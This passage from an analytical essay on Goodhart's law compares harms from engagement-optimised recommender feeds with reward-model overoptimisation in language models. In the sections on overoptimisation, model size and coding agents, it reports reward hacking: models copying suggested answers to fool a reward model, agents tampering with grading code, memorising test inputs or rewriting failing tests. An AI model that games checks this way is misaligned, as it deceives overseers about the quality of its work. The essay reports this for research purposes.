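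The recommender also takes time to react. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the campaign week, and overall use by 2.18 per cent. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the clips. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, learned from the campaign that these users liked such videos, and then recommended more. An experiment that ends before the recommender has finished adjusting may therefore measure a temporary state.

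This explanation predicts larger effects in longer trials and in trials that change the feed for whole schools or towns, though neither the size nor the direction of the effects is guaranteed. Felton allows that the benefits of quitting might fade as people get used to it, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that some social feedback dampens or reverses an effect. Until someone runs such trials, the explanation is a reason to give less weight to small measured effects, as in the third row of the table, but not a reason to believe in large ones.

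#### People who are hard to sway

Finally, feeds may change what people see without changing what they think. In Kalra's experiment, users given the random feed saw 27 per cent fewer "toxic" posts, which mainly attacked India's Muslim minority. But they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see, as if they were seeking them out. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and Kalra could rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points.

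This is good evidence that attitudes are stubborn, but the change in exposure was smaller than it sounds, because people on the random feed also saw fewer posts of every kind. By Kalra's averages, toxic posts fell from about 7.7 per cent of what people saw to about 6.5 per cent. If people are hard to sway, even a large change in exposure should not change their attitudes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with such a change on X. Cutting people's exposure to hostile political posts by 91 per cent for a week warmed their feelings towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which suggests that attitudes can move, but not very far in a week.

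### Can anything count against the thesis?

A sceptic can make the more serious complaint that if defenders would have taken large harms as confirmation, and they explain every small harm by weak pressure, no experiment on a feed can count against them. Testing a stronger optimiser would not help, because they could always say that the breaking point is higher still. The theory has a model for almost any result, from steady gains to collapse. *Embedded Agency* also holds that a proxy can break down without warning. If so, even a long run of good results is what the thesis would predict, and nothing observed before the disaster could refute defenders who argue this way.

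The complaint is correct about one version of the thesis. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it far enough. They call this the weak version because it applies only in the limit of extreme optimisation. A quantitative version would include an estimate of how much optimisation causes bad outcomes and how that amount depends on the goal.

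Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether even the weak version is true. They argue that current science may be unable to settle the question, because a direct test would be reckless and a formal model detailed enough to capture the argument for the weak version might be too complex to analyse.

A claim that holds only in the limit may be true even if it can't be tested, but it gives no reason to expect harm from any particular system. Evidence of harm from feeds, whether small or large, therefore neither supports nor refutes it.

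Defenders who want feeds to count as evidence need something closer to the quantitative version. Before seeing the results, they have to estimate how hard a feed optimises and predict how the goal will change with that pressure. For example, they might predict that choosing each post from 300 candidates will leave users more satisfied than a random feed does, but that choosing from 30,000 will leave them at least 0.1 standard deviations less satisfied. If satisfaction kept rising instead, they would have been wrong about feeds and could not blame weak pressure.

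The defenders have mostly not done this for feeds. Russell described a mechanism but did not predict how large its effect would be. Vendrov and Nixon put a number on the harm, but it was a guess.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closer, because they derive, for several kinds of error, how the goal responds to selection. Anyone who measured the errors in a real feed's scores could use their method to predict the effect in advance. They did not do this themselves, and their recommender was simulated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did fit curves of this response, but for language models in a laboratory.

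The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore largely right about the thesis as people have applied it to feeds, but not about the thesis in general, which others have stated precisely enough to test elsewhere. The appeal to weak pressure also has some merit, because researchers can estimate the pressure from candidate counts and prediction accuracy without looking at harm. But defenders mostly made that appeal after the results came in, so it deserves less credit than a prediction would.

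The opposite mistake is to cite feeds as proof when the harms look large. The Effective Altruism Forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* calls Russell's argument about recommenders making users more predictable a "pretty bold and surprising claim" and asks what supports it. Someone who presents a claim like this as an established example of Goodhart's law, then sets feeds aside as weak optimisers when experiments find small effects, is counting only the evidence that suits them.

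Bayes' theorem does not allow this. With the original numbers, finding large harms would have raised belief in the thesis from 0.67 to 0.92, so finding small ones has to lower it. The average of the two updated beliefs, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the starting belief. The chance of small harms is 0.6 and the chance of large ones is 0.4, so the average is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.92 ≈ 0.67. By the same rule, sceptics who treat small harms as a refutation must accept that large ones would have supported the thesis, rather than blaming those on careless companies or users' bad taste.

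### A test that would separate B from C

Most experiments compare a platform's ranking with a single alternative. This gives only two points on the curve, too few to show whether harm accelerates, grows steadily or levels off as optimisation pressure rises. To separate B from C, researchers need to randomly assign groups to several levels of optimisation, including levels higher than the platform uses now, and plot how well the goal is met at each level.

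Researchers could vary the strength of optimisation in three ways. They could change how much weight a post's score gives to predicted engagement relative to other signals, such as the user's stated interests. They could change the degree of personalisation, from one ranking for everybody to one based on each user's full history. Or they could change the number of candidates, so that the feed picks each post from 30, 300 or 3,000.

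Changing the number of candidates is probably the cleanest method, because it leaves the proxy unchanged and alters only how hard the system selects on it. Whichever method they use, researchers should measure the strength of optimisation by how far engagement exceeds that of a random feed, since a change in settings may have little effect on what people see.

They also need to choose the goal in advance and say whose it is. The users' goal might be to feel glad a month later about the time they spent, while the company's might be to have them still using the service after a year.

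In an invented example of B, the effect on the goal compared with a random feed is 0.02d − 0.04d² standard deviations, where d is the dose and d = 1 for the present feed. At half the present dose, the effect is zero. At the present dose it is −0.02, which most experiments would miss. At double the dose it is −0.12, and at triple the dose it is −0.30. Under C, the effect might stay at around −0.02 throughout.

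A study comparing two groups needs about 15.7/δ² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ standard deviations with the usual two-sided 5 per cent test.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |

In the example, confirming the harm at the present dose would take about 39,000 people in each group. Comparing the present dose with double the dose would take only about 1,600, because the difference between them is 0.10. A high-dose experiment can therefore test B with far fewer people than a study of the feed as it is. But researchers would be giving people a feed they suspect is harmful. A company that already tests more engaging rankings on its users could collect much of the evidence just by adding survey questions.

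Some designs need more people than the table suggests. Showing that the curve bends takes at least three doses. If those were a random feed, the present dose and double the present dose, the example would need about 7,400 people in each group. Studies must also recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. Only about 40 per cent of participants in the experiment by Stray and colleagues answered the final survey. At that rate, a study that needs 39,000 answers per group must recruit almost 100,000 people per group.

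Measuring people before as well as after the change reduces the sample size needed. If the earlier score has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one, adjusting for it cuts the sample from 39,000 to about 14,000.

To capture effects that spread between people, researchers would have to assign whole communities to each dose, as Felton recommends. People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so each extra person from a town adds less information. If each town has 1,000 users and 1 per cent of the variation in the outcome lies between towns, the study would need eleven times as many people. Each group would then need about 430,000 people to detect a difference of 0.02, but only about 17,000 to detect a difference of 0.10.

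The experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests two further precautions. Each group needs its own copy of the recommender, because a shared one would learn from users at one dose and change the feeds of users at another. The study also has to run long enough for each copy to finish adjusting.

If a well-run test found that the goal held steady up to three times the present dose, that would be evidence against a harm that grows gradually, but not against a sudden failure at a hundred times the present dose.

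### The nearest experiments so far

Piccardi and colleagues came closest to varying a dose on a live feed. In July and August 2024, 1,256 US users of X completed one of two parallel ten-day experiments, which changed their feeds for the final seven days. One experiment cut hostile political posts by 91 per cent, and feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06). The other added such posts, raising exposure by 23 per cent, and feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79).

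At face value, adding hostile posts had more than four times as much effect per percentage point of exposure as removing them. B predicts this kind of acceleration. But the intervals are wide, and a linear effect of 0.3 degrees for every 10 per cent change in exposure would fit both results. The added posts also differed from the removed ones, because the researchers added only hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics.

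The researchers varied the amount of hostile content, not how strongly the feed optimised for engagement. They found no significant effect on how often people liked or reshared posts, and hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than moderate ones. But political posts of all kinds attracted more engagement than other posts, so a feed that optimised harder for engagement might still show hostile ones more often.

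In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) varied engagement and personalisation themselves on a small website they had built. In May and June 2025, they showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right. Each person clicked on one article and could then like it, share it or do neither. People favoured articles from their own side. After clicking, people with extreme views liked or shared the article about half the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

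In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each person's choices changed the list that later participants saw. One version ranked articles by clicks alone and showed everyone the same list. The other weighted a click 101 times as heavily if it led to a like or share, and kept separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing users.

If extreme users like or share half of what they click on and other users like or share 35 per cent, an extreme user's click is worth 51 points on average and anyone else's is worth 36. Articles that extreme users prefer therefore climb the list, and less extreme users on the same side then see them first. Left-wing and right-wing users clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often than in the version that counted only clicks, and on centrist articles 15 to 20 per cent less often. Centrists showed no significant change.

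The experiment had only these two versions, so it can't separate the effect of engagement from that of personalisation, or show how the effects change as either increases. D'Ignazi and colleagues simulated the levels in between with a computer model based on the first experiment. In the model, extreme and polarized clicking rose steadily with both the weight on likes and shares and the degree of personalisation, and personalisation had the stronger effect on polarization. The model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the results from real participants, but only across eight averages, all from the two versions people had used, so its predictions for the intermediate levels remain untested.

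These results show that stronger rewards for engagement can change what people read, which is a necessary step for many of the harms in B. They are weak evidence for B itself, because D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks but did not measure attitudes or whether anyone regretted what they had read. The high dose was also close to the maximum for that system, because when a like or share already counts 101 times as much as a click, raising the reward further can hardly change the order of ten articles.

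The two missing combinations are engagement rewards without personalisation and personalisation without engagement rewards, and testing them would take about 1,500 more participants. Asking each of them afterwards whether the article was worth reading would also measure the user's goal directly.

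## Checking whether divergence grows with optimisation pressure

Only the companies that run feeds can increase the optimisation pressure on them, and what users want from a feed is hard to measure. Language models are easier to study. Developers train chatbots partly by asking people to compare pairs of answers, fitting a reward model to those judgements, and optimising the chatbot to score well on it. Researchers can vary the optimisation pressure, and if they find a stand-in for human judgement, they can also measure how well the chatbot's answers meet the goal.

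### A gold judge and its imitators

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, tests whether a proxy diverges further from the goal as optimisation pressure grows. Collecting human judgements at many levels of pressure would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the goal. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly indicates its size.) The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices. Each smaller model was a proxy, with errors that came from its limited size and data.

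They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning updates the model in steps, each building on the last and making high-scoring answers a little more likely.

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved the answers, and wrote their results in terms of its square root, d. For best-of-n, the divergence in nats is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

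With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score over the unoptimised model. The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score started falling later. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

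The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The extrapolation was smaller than the increase in n suggests, though, because 60 times as many answers raises the divergence only from about 6 nats to 10, and d by about 30 per cent.

Gao and colleagues read the linear term, ad, as the part that regressional Goodhart affects. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, and the gold score grew more slowly from the start, so part of the gain the proxy predicted was already missing. Regressional Goodhart with normal, independent error can't explain the bend, because in that model the goal never falls. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to cause most of the bend. As optimisation continues, the answers look less and less like the ones the proxy learned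 from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the formulas might break down for models that could.

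### How little of the bend shows under weak pressure

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, with gains measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

| d | Answers to choose from | Gain if the bend is ignored | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 or 3 | 0.300 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.200 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.800 | 0.900 |
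| 4 | 24 million | 2.400 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 12 quadrillion | 3.600 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 3 here, and falls to zero at d = a/b, which is 6. Beyond that point, the optimised system is worse than the original.

At d = 0.5, the bend lowers the gain by only 0.025 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small between two groups would take about 25,000 people in each, and the researchers would also need to know in advance that a straight line would have given 0.300. Without that knowledge, they would probably draw a straight line through their one result. Its slope would be 0.55, so they would predict a gain of 1.65 at d = 3, where the true gain is 0.90, and 3.30 at d = 6, where the true gain is zero.

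The bend is therefore barely visible in data collected at weak pressure, which supports the view that experiments on feeds can't rule out serious harm at higher pressure. But the small harms already found can't be the early part of this curve, because it shows a gain at weak pressure.

Best-of-n also does damage slowly. In this example, wiping out the gain would take 12 quadrillion answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from its starting point, because it doesn't rely on the original model producing an extreme answer by chance.

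### The same shape with other methods

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They measured quality as the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones. Under all three methods, quality rose and then fell as they let the model move further from its starting point. The models with the loosest limits on this movement did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

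The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but so did a formula of the best-of-n type, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation. Like the gold model, GPT-4 is also only a stand-in for readers.

More data about the goal should delay the trouble. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

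√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. While K is the smaller of the two, allowing more optimisation brings more gain. Once K passes log M, the data run out of useful information and further optimisation can't help. The logarithm makes this limit hard to shift. In the simplest case of their exact bound, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only 37 per cent.

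They tested the part of the formula about data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M explained only 57 per cent. So the returns to data clearly diminish, but it is less certain that the peak gain follows the square root of log M rather than log M.

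Aouad and colleagues describe a limit on the gain, so their formula levels off, while the formulas of Gao and colleagues turn down. The difference depends on how the proxy scores unfamiliar answers. A proxy that always gave the best estimate its data allowed would score them near the average, and optimising it harder would at worst bring no further gain. The gold score falls when a proxy gives unfamiliar answers high scores that its data don't support.

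### Longer training against a flawed judge

Studies from 2026 vary the optimisation pressure by training for longer, often on tasks whose answers researchers can check. Many use a verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether an answer meets the requirements.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two verifiers for medical questions. The weaker verifier agreed with a reference panel of models about 80 per cent of the time, and the stronger 92 per cent. The model trained with the weaker verifier peaked on a separate medical benchmark at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, but it was still better than before training. The model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

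In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained with a verifier that had one flaw ended up worse than it started. Its true score was 0.731 before training. After 150 steps with an exact verifier, the score averaged 0.871. With the flawed verifier, the model appeared to reach 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Other flaws had different effects, and one did no harm.

The largest fall is in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a small model learned arithmetic from an imperfect reward model. Each problem came with a suggested answer, but only 30 per cent of the suggestions were right. The model's accuracy reached 81.8 per cent, then fell to 31.8 per cent as it learned to copy the suggestion almost every time. Meanwhile, the score it received from the reward model rose to 0.959.

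In the same experiment, when the researchers checked 5 per cent of the answers and used the results to correct the reward model's errors, final accuracy was 98.1 per cent, as good as checking every answer. Simply mixing the checked answers in with the reward model's scores did not help, and accuracy ended at 32.0 per cent.

Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar benefit from retraining the proxy on fresh judgements during training. If their reinforcement-learning formula held between updates, dividing training into k rounds would add bd ln k to the final gain. The retraining would reduce the bend but leave the regressional shortfall unchanged.

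Feeds also learn constantly from fresh data, but mostly from clicks, replies and viewing time. This data corrects the system's predictions of engagement, but it would take something like regular user surveys to correct the difference between engagement and what users want.

Hypothesis C, that harm stays small however hard anyone optimises, is therefore false as a general claim about proxies, though it could still be true of a particular one. The strong medical verifier showed no decline over the same length of training, so whether optimisation pressure does damage depends heavily on the quality of the proxy.

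### The tails of real reward models

Heavy-tailed error can wipe out the gains from optimisation, so it matters how strong the evidence is that reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested for light tails by scoring 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

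Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring text they found was so unlike anything the chatbot would write that using it for 1 per cent of answers would produce about 13 nats of divergence, while raising the average score by only 0.026. Heavy tails would allow the opposite, a large rise in the average score with little divergence.

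A later study, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), gives a consistent result for a newer reward model's scores on competition mathematics. In nine further cases picked to check an earlier result, the top fifth of the scores closely followed a normal curve, although the rest did not. But the top fifth is far less extreme than the one-in-a-million scores that matter under strong selection.

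These are the tails of the scores, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If the scores of wrong answers vary more, best-of-n can select a wrong answer more often as n grows, even when both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

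In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested how often this kind of failure happens, using 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were no worse than average. All six exceptions involved writing code. One model did best when choosing between two answers, and its choices were right 5.9 percentage points less often when it chose from 32. Three others got worse from the start as the number of answers increased.

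One of those three was a Starling model of the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues had tested, and its choices became 16.5 points less accurate. Another had 340 billion parameters. A proxy could therefore be unsafe even if its tails looked light or the model was very large.

The 59 better results are reassuring about best-of-n with up to 32 answers, but they don't show what would happen with more. A fault that affects only the top one in 10,000 scores can change the average result of best-of-100 by at most 1 per cent of the full range. Gui and colleagues prove that no set of answers, however good the results, can show that the curve will keep rising beyond the size of that set.

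### Do more capable systems overoptimise more?

A more capable system might find flaws in a proxy that a weaker one would miss. It might also be better at the task itself and have less need of them. Evidence exists for both. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorts published findings on reward hacking and overoptimisation by whether the problem gets worse with scale, gets better, or stays much the same, and has entries under all three. (Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of doing the task.)

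Gao and colleagues optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxies and found that model size had almost no effect on overoptimisation. The larger model gained less because it gave better answers from the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimise sooner. With only two sizes, they could not rule out a trend over a wider range.

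The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, a video game and diabetes treatment. They wrote nine flawed proxies by hand and varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at some threshold.

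In one traffic simulation, an agent controls a car that has to join a motorway. The goal is to keep journeys short, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged. This let the many cars already on the motorway go faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey. Tests on small networks alone would have given no reason to expect this.

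Training time and precision of control mattered as well as size. In the video game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In another traffic test, letting the agent control its car more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy hardly changed. Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward even where hacking occurred, although the correlation was negative in the merging example. More capable agents sometimes did better. When the proxy in the video game was to survive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points.

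The results of Pan and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues compared large and small models at the same divergence from their starting points. Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, when the larger ones may have moved further from where they began. Greater capability could then do harm by increasing optimisation pressure, even if it makes no difference at a given pressure. The proxies also differed. A hand-written proxy such as average speed can have one large loophole that an agent either finds or misses, while a learned reward model may have many small errors that an optimiser exploits gradually. No one has run both comparisons on the same task to check these explanations.

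Later tests of model size also disagree:

- In the experiments with direct training methods, Rafailov and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimise almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. But in these methods, one model has to learn people's preferences as well as write the answers, so the larger model may have done better because it was a better proxy.

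- Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models of four sizes. When the judge reasoned before choosing between two stories, the largest writer, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 steps. The writer with 4 billion peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest near the end of the 460 steps recorded. When the judge answered without reasoning, larger writers simply did better.

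The reasoning judges in the second experiment had been more accurate on ordinary pairs of stories, so accuracy there was a poor guide to how reliable they would be under optimisation. The gold judge answered without reasoning, which may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. It also rated one writer highly although 94 per cent of that writer's stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, its choices did not clearly favour writers trained by either kind of judge.

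*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a different kind of threshold, in which visible reward hacking appeared only in models that could also predict what the evaluator would accept. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked its reward only 8 per cent of the time. A system may therefore look safe just because it is too weak to predict how its work will be judged.

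For coding agents, which write and test software by themselves, greater ability has so far tended to reduce divergence. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test results was larger on longer tasks. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

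Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and with some agents the gap grew. This suggests that the extra optimisation pressure went partly into passing the visible tests. However, the gap can widen without actual performance getting worse, if performance improves less than the visible test scores.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports how often 13 models took shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or tampering with the code that graded them. The rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent and depended heavily on training. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones.

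Such figures don't establish a trend with capability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the models differ in training, prompts and design as well as size. Comparing the two DeepSeek models is more informative because they are closely related, but the comparison covers only one family and one kind of training.

| Evidence | What increased | Effect on divergence or hacking |
|---|---|---|
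| Gao and colleagues | Model size, 1.2 to 6 billion | Almost none at the same KL divergence |
| Pan and colleagues | Agent capability, mainly network size | Worse with five of nine proxies, suddenly with four |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Model size, 1 to 6.9 billion | Less overoptimisation |
| Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judge | Writer size, 0.6 to 8 billion | Earlier decline for the larger writers |
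| Raychev and colleagues, judge without reasoning | Writer size, 0.6 to 8 billion | Larger writers did better |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | Model size, from 1.5 billion | Little hacking in the smallest model |
| Zhao and colleagues | General ability of coding models | Smaller gap between visible and hidden tests |

Much of this would make sense if hacking were most common among models of middling ability. A very weak model can't find the flaw, a somewhat stronger one can find it but can't do the task properly, and an even stronger one has less need to cheat. The rise in shortcuts on harder tasks fits this pattern, since a strong model is less able to do a harder task properly. But the pattern doesn't explain the agents that stopped merging. They could merge, but stopped because they scored higher on the proxy by not merging. Extra ability gives no protection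 when a proxy rewards the wrong behaviour more than the right one.

### Why no feed has a place on these curves

The number of posts a feed chooses from isn't enough to place it on the worked curve, because the constants a and b are specific to a proxy and goal, and no one has measured them for a feed. Picking the best of 512 posts gives a divergence of about 5.2 nats, so d is about 2.3, a little short of the peak on the worked curve. With another b, the same feed could be far short of the peak or well past it.

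Even the position along the horizontal axis means little, because KL divergence counts every change in what a system does, including changes that don't affect the proxy. Showing only posts published in even-numbered minutes would move a feed 0.69 nats from a random feed and leave engagement unchanged. Choosing the more engaging of two random posts would raise engagement but move the feed only 0.19 nats.

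Gao and colleagues saw the same problem when they compared their two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its score also began to fall at a higher divergence. They concluded that KL divergence works well as a scale within a single method but should not be used to compare methods.

Heavy-tailed scores make the comparison even less reliable, because a tiny divergence can then bring an enormous rise in the proxy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rise stays limited under best-of-n, because n draws are unlikely to include the most extreme scores. Training under a limit on KL divergence does not limit the rise in this way. Two systems with the same divergence can therefore apply very different amounts of pressure. Zhang and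 colleagues recommend limiting Rényi divergence instead, a related measure that more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare outcomes.

For a feed, the divergence also depends on the starting point. Picking one post from a given list of 512 is a divergence of 6.2 nats from choosing at random from that list. If the list was itself a random sample of a larger stock of posts, the divergence from choosing at random from that stock is 5.2 nats. The laboratory curves also describe single answers to single prompts, while a feed's divergence adds up from post to post.

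Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when the two methods were compared by the rise in the proxy score. That supports comparing feeds by how far their engagement exceeds that of a random feed, but this comparison still would not show the point at which feeds begin to serve the users' own goal less well.

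## Extrapolating from recommenders to stronger optimisers

No one can place a feed on the language-model curves, so people who cite feeds in arguments about advanced AI have to assume that the stronger system is similar enough to a feed for the same results to hold.

### A checklist for carrying a result over

Four questions help to test that assumption:

- Are the goal and the proxy the same? Knowing how well engagement tracks enjoyment doesn't help anyone judge how well passing tests tracks good software.
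- Is the stronger system limited to the same kinds of action? A proxy may have held up only because the weaker system had no way to exploit its flaws.
- Do the proxy's errors have the same structure? Random errors do limited damage under selection, but errors that are largest for the worst outcomes can do a great deal.
- Will the system stay within the range of situations in which people have compared the proxy with the goal? Extremal failures lie outside it.

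If a company doubles the number of posts its feed chooses from, the answer to all four questions is probably yes, and the company can expect similar results. A feed of AI-made videos has the same goal and proxy, but it can show people things unlike anything they have responded to before, so the comparison is weaker. It is weaker still for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own.

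| Question | A feed | An agent that writes software |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and proxy | Users want time well spent and the company wants lasting use; the proxy is predicted engagement | The client wants software that works; the proxy is passing tests or getting a good rating |
| Actions | Picks among posts that people have already made | Plans over many steps, writes new material and may be able to edit the tests |
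| Errors | Poor predictions, and engagement that users don't value | Gaps in the tests, which the agent can search for |
| Range | Mostly posts like those users have responded to before | Possibly programs and situations that no one has evaluated |

The difference in actions matters most because it also affects the errors and the range. An agent pursuing a long-term goal can take steps that help only later, and it can keep revising what it writes instead of choosing from a fixed stock. A chatbot can also ask users what worries them and adapt its next message to the answer, while a feed can only infer this from their behaviour.

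An agent may even be able to alter the measure. A ranking model can't change how X counts likes, but a coding agent with access to the test files can rewrite a test that its program fails. This raises its score without improving the software, even if scores closely matched quality before.

Mou, Yan and colleagues (2026) raise a wider version of this concern. They observe that regulations resemble the reward functions used to train models, since both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but leave their purpose partly unstated. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated social environments, to study whether models that learn to exploit rewards also find loopholes in society's rules.

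These differences limit what either side can infer about agents from the harms of recommender feeds. Anyone who argues that small harms can't show that agents are safe would also have to accept that large harms couldn't have shown that they are dangerous.

### Three curves through the same result

Even without a change in the kind of system, one small effect is compatible with very different futures. Suppose an experiment with about 3,000 people in each group compares a feed with a barely ranked one and finds no effect on satisfaction, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Let p be the optimisation pressure, with p = 1 for the present feed. Here are three invented ways in which the effect might depend on p:

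| Shape | Formula | p = 1 | p = 5 | p = 10 | p = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth in harm | −0.02p | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Rise, then fall | 0.04p − 0.004p² | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Sudden threshold | 0.02p up to p = 15, then −3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −3.00 |

All three effects at p = 1 lie well within the interval, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one curve to another. A test at five times the pressure would count against steady growth in harm, but the other two curves give the same result there. A test at ten times the pressure would separate those two. Even these tests could not distinguish the threshold curve from a fourth possibility, in which users' satisfaction keeps rising for ever.

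If a larger experiment confirmed a harm of 0.02, all three shapes would still be possible with different constants. The curve that rises and then falls would fit only if the present feed were past the point where the gain disappears, which would make further optimisation look much more dangerous.

Anyone who extrapolates must therefore infer the shape of the curve from other evidence. Reward-model experiments often show a rise and then a fall, and some of the simulated agents studied by Pan and colleagues crossed sudden thresholds. Neither result establishes which shape applies to feeds.

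### When greater capability becomes catastrophic

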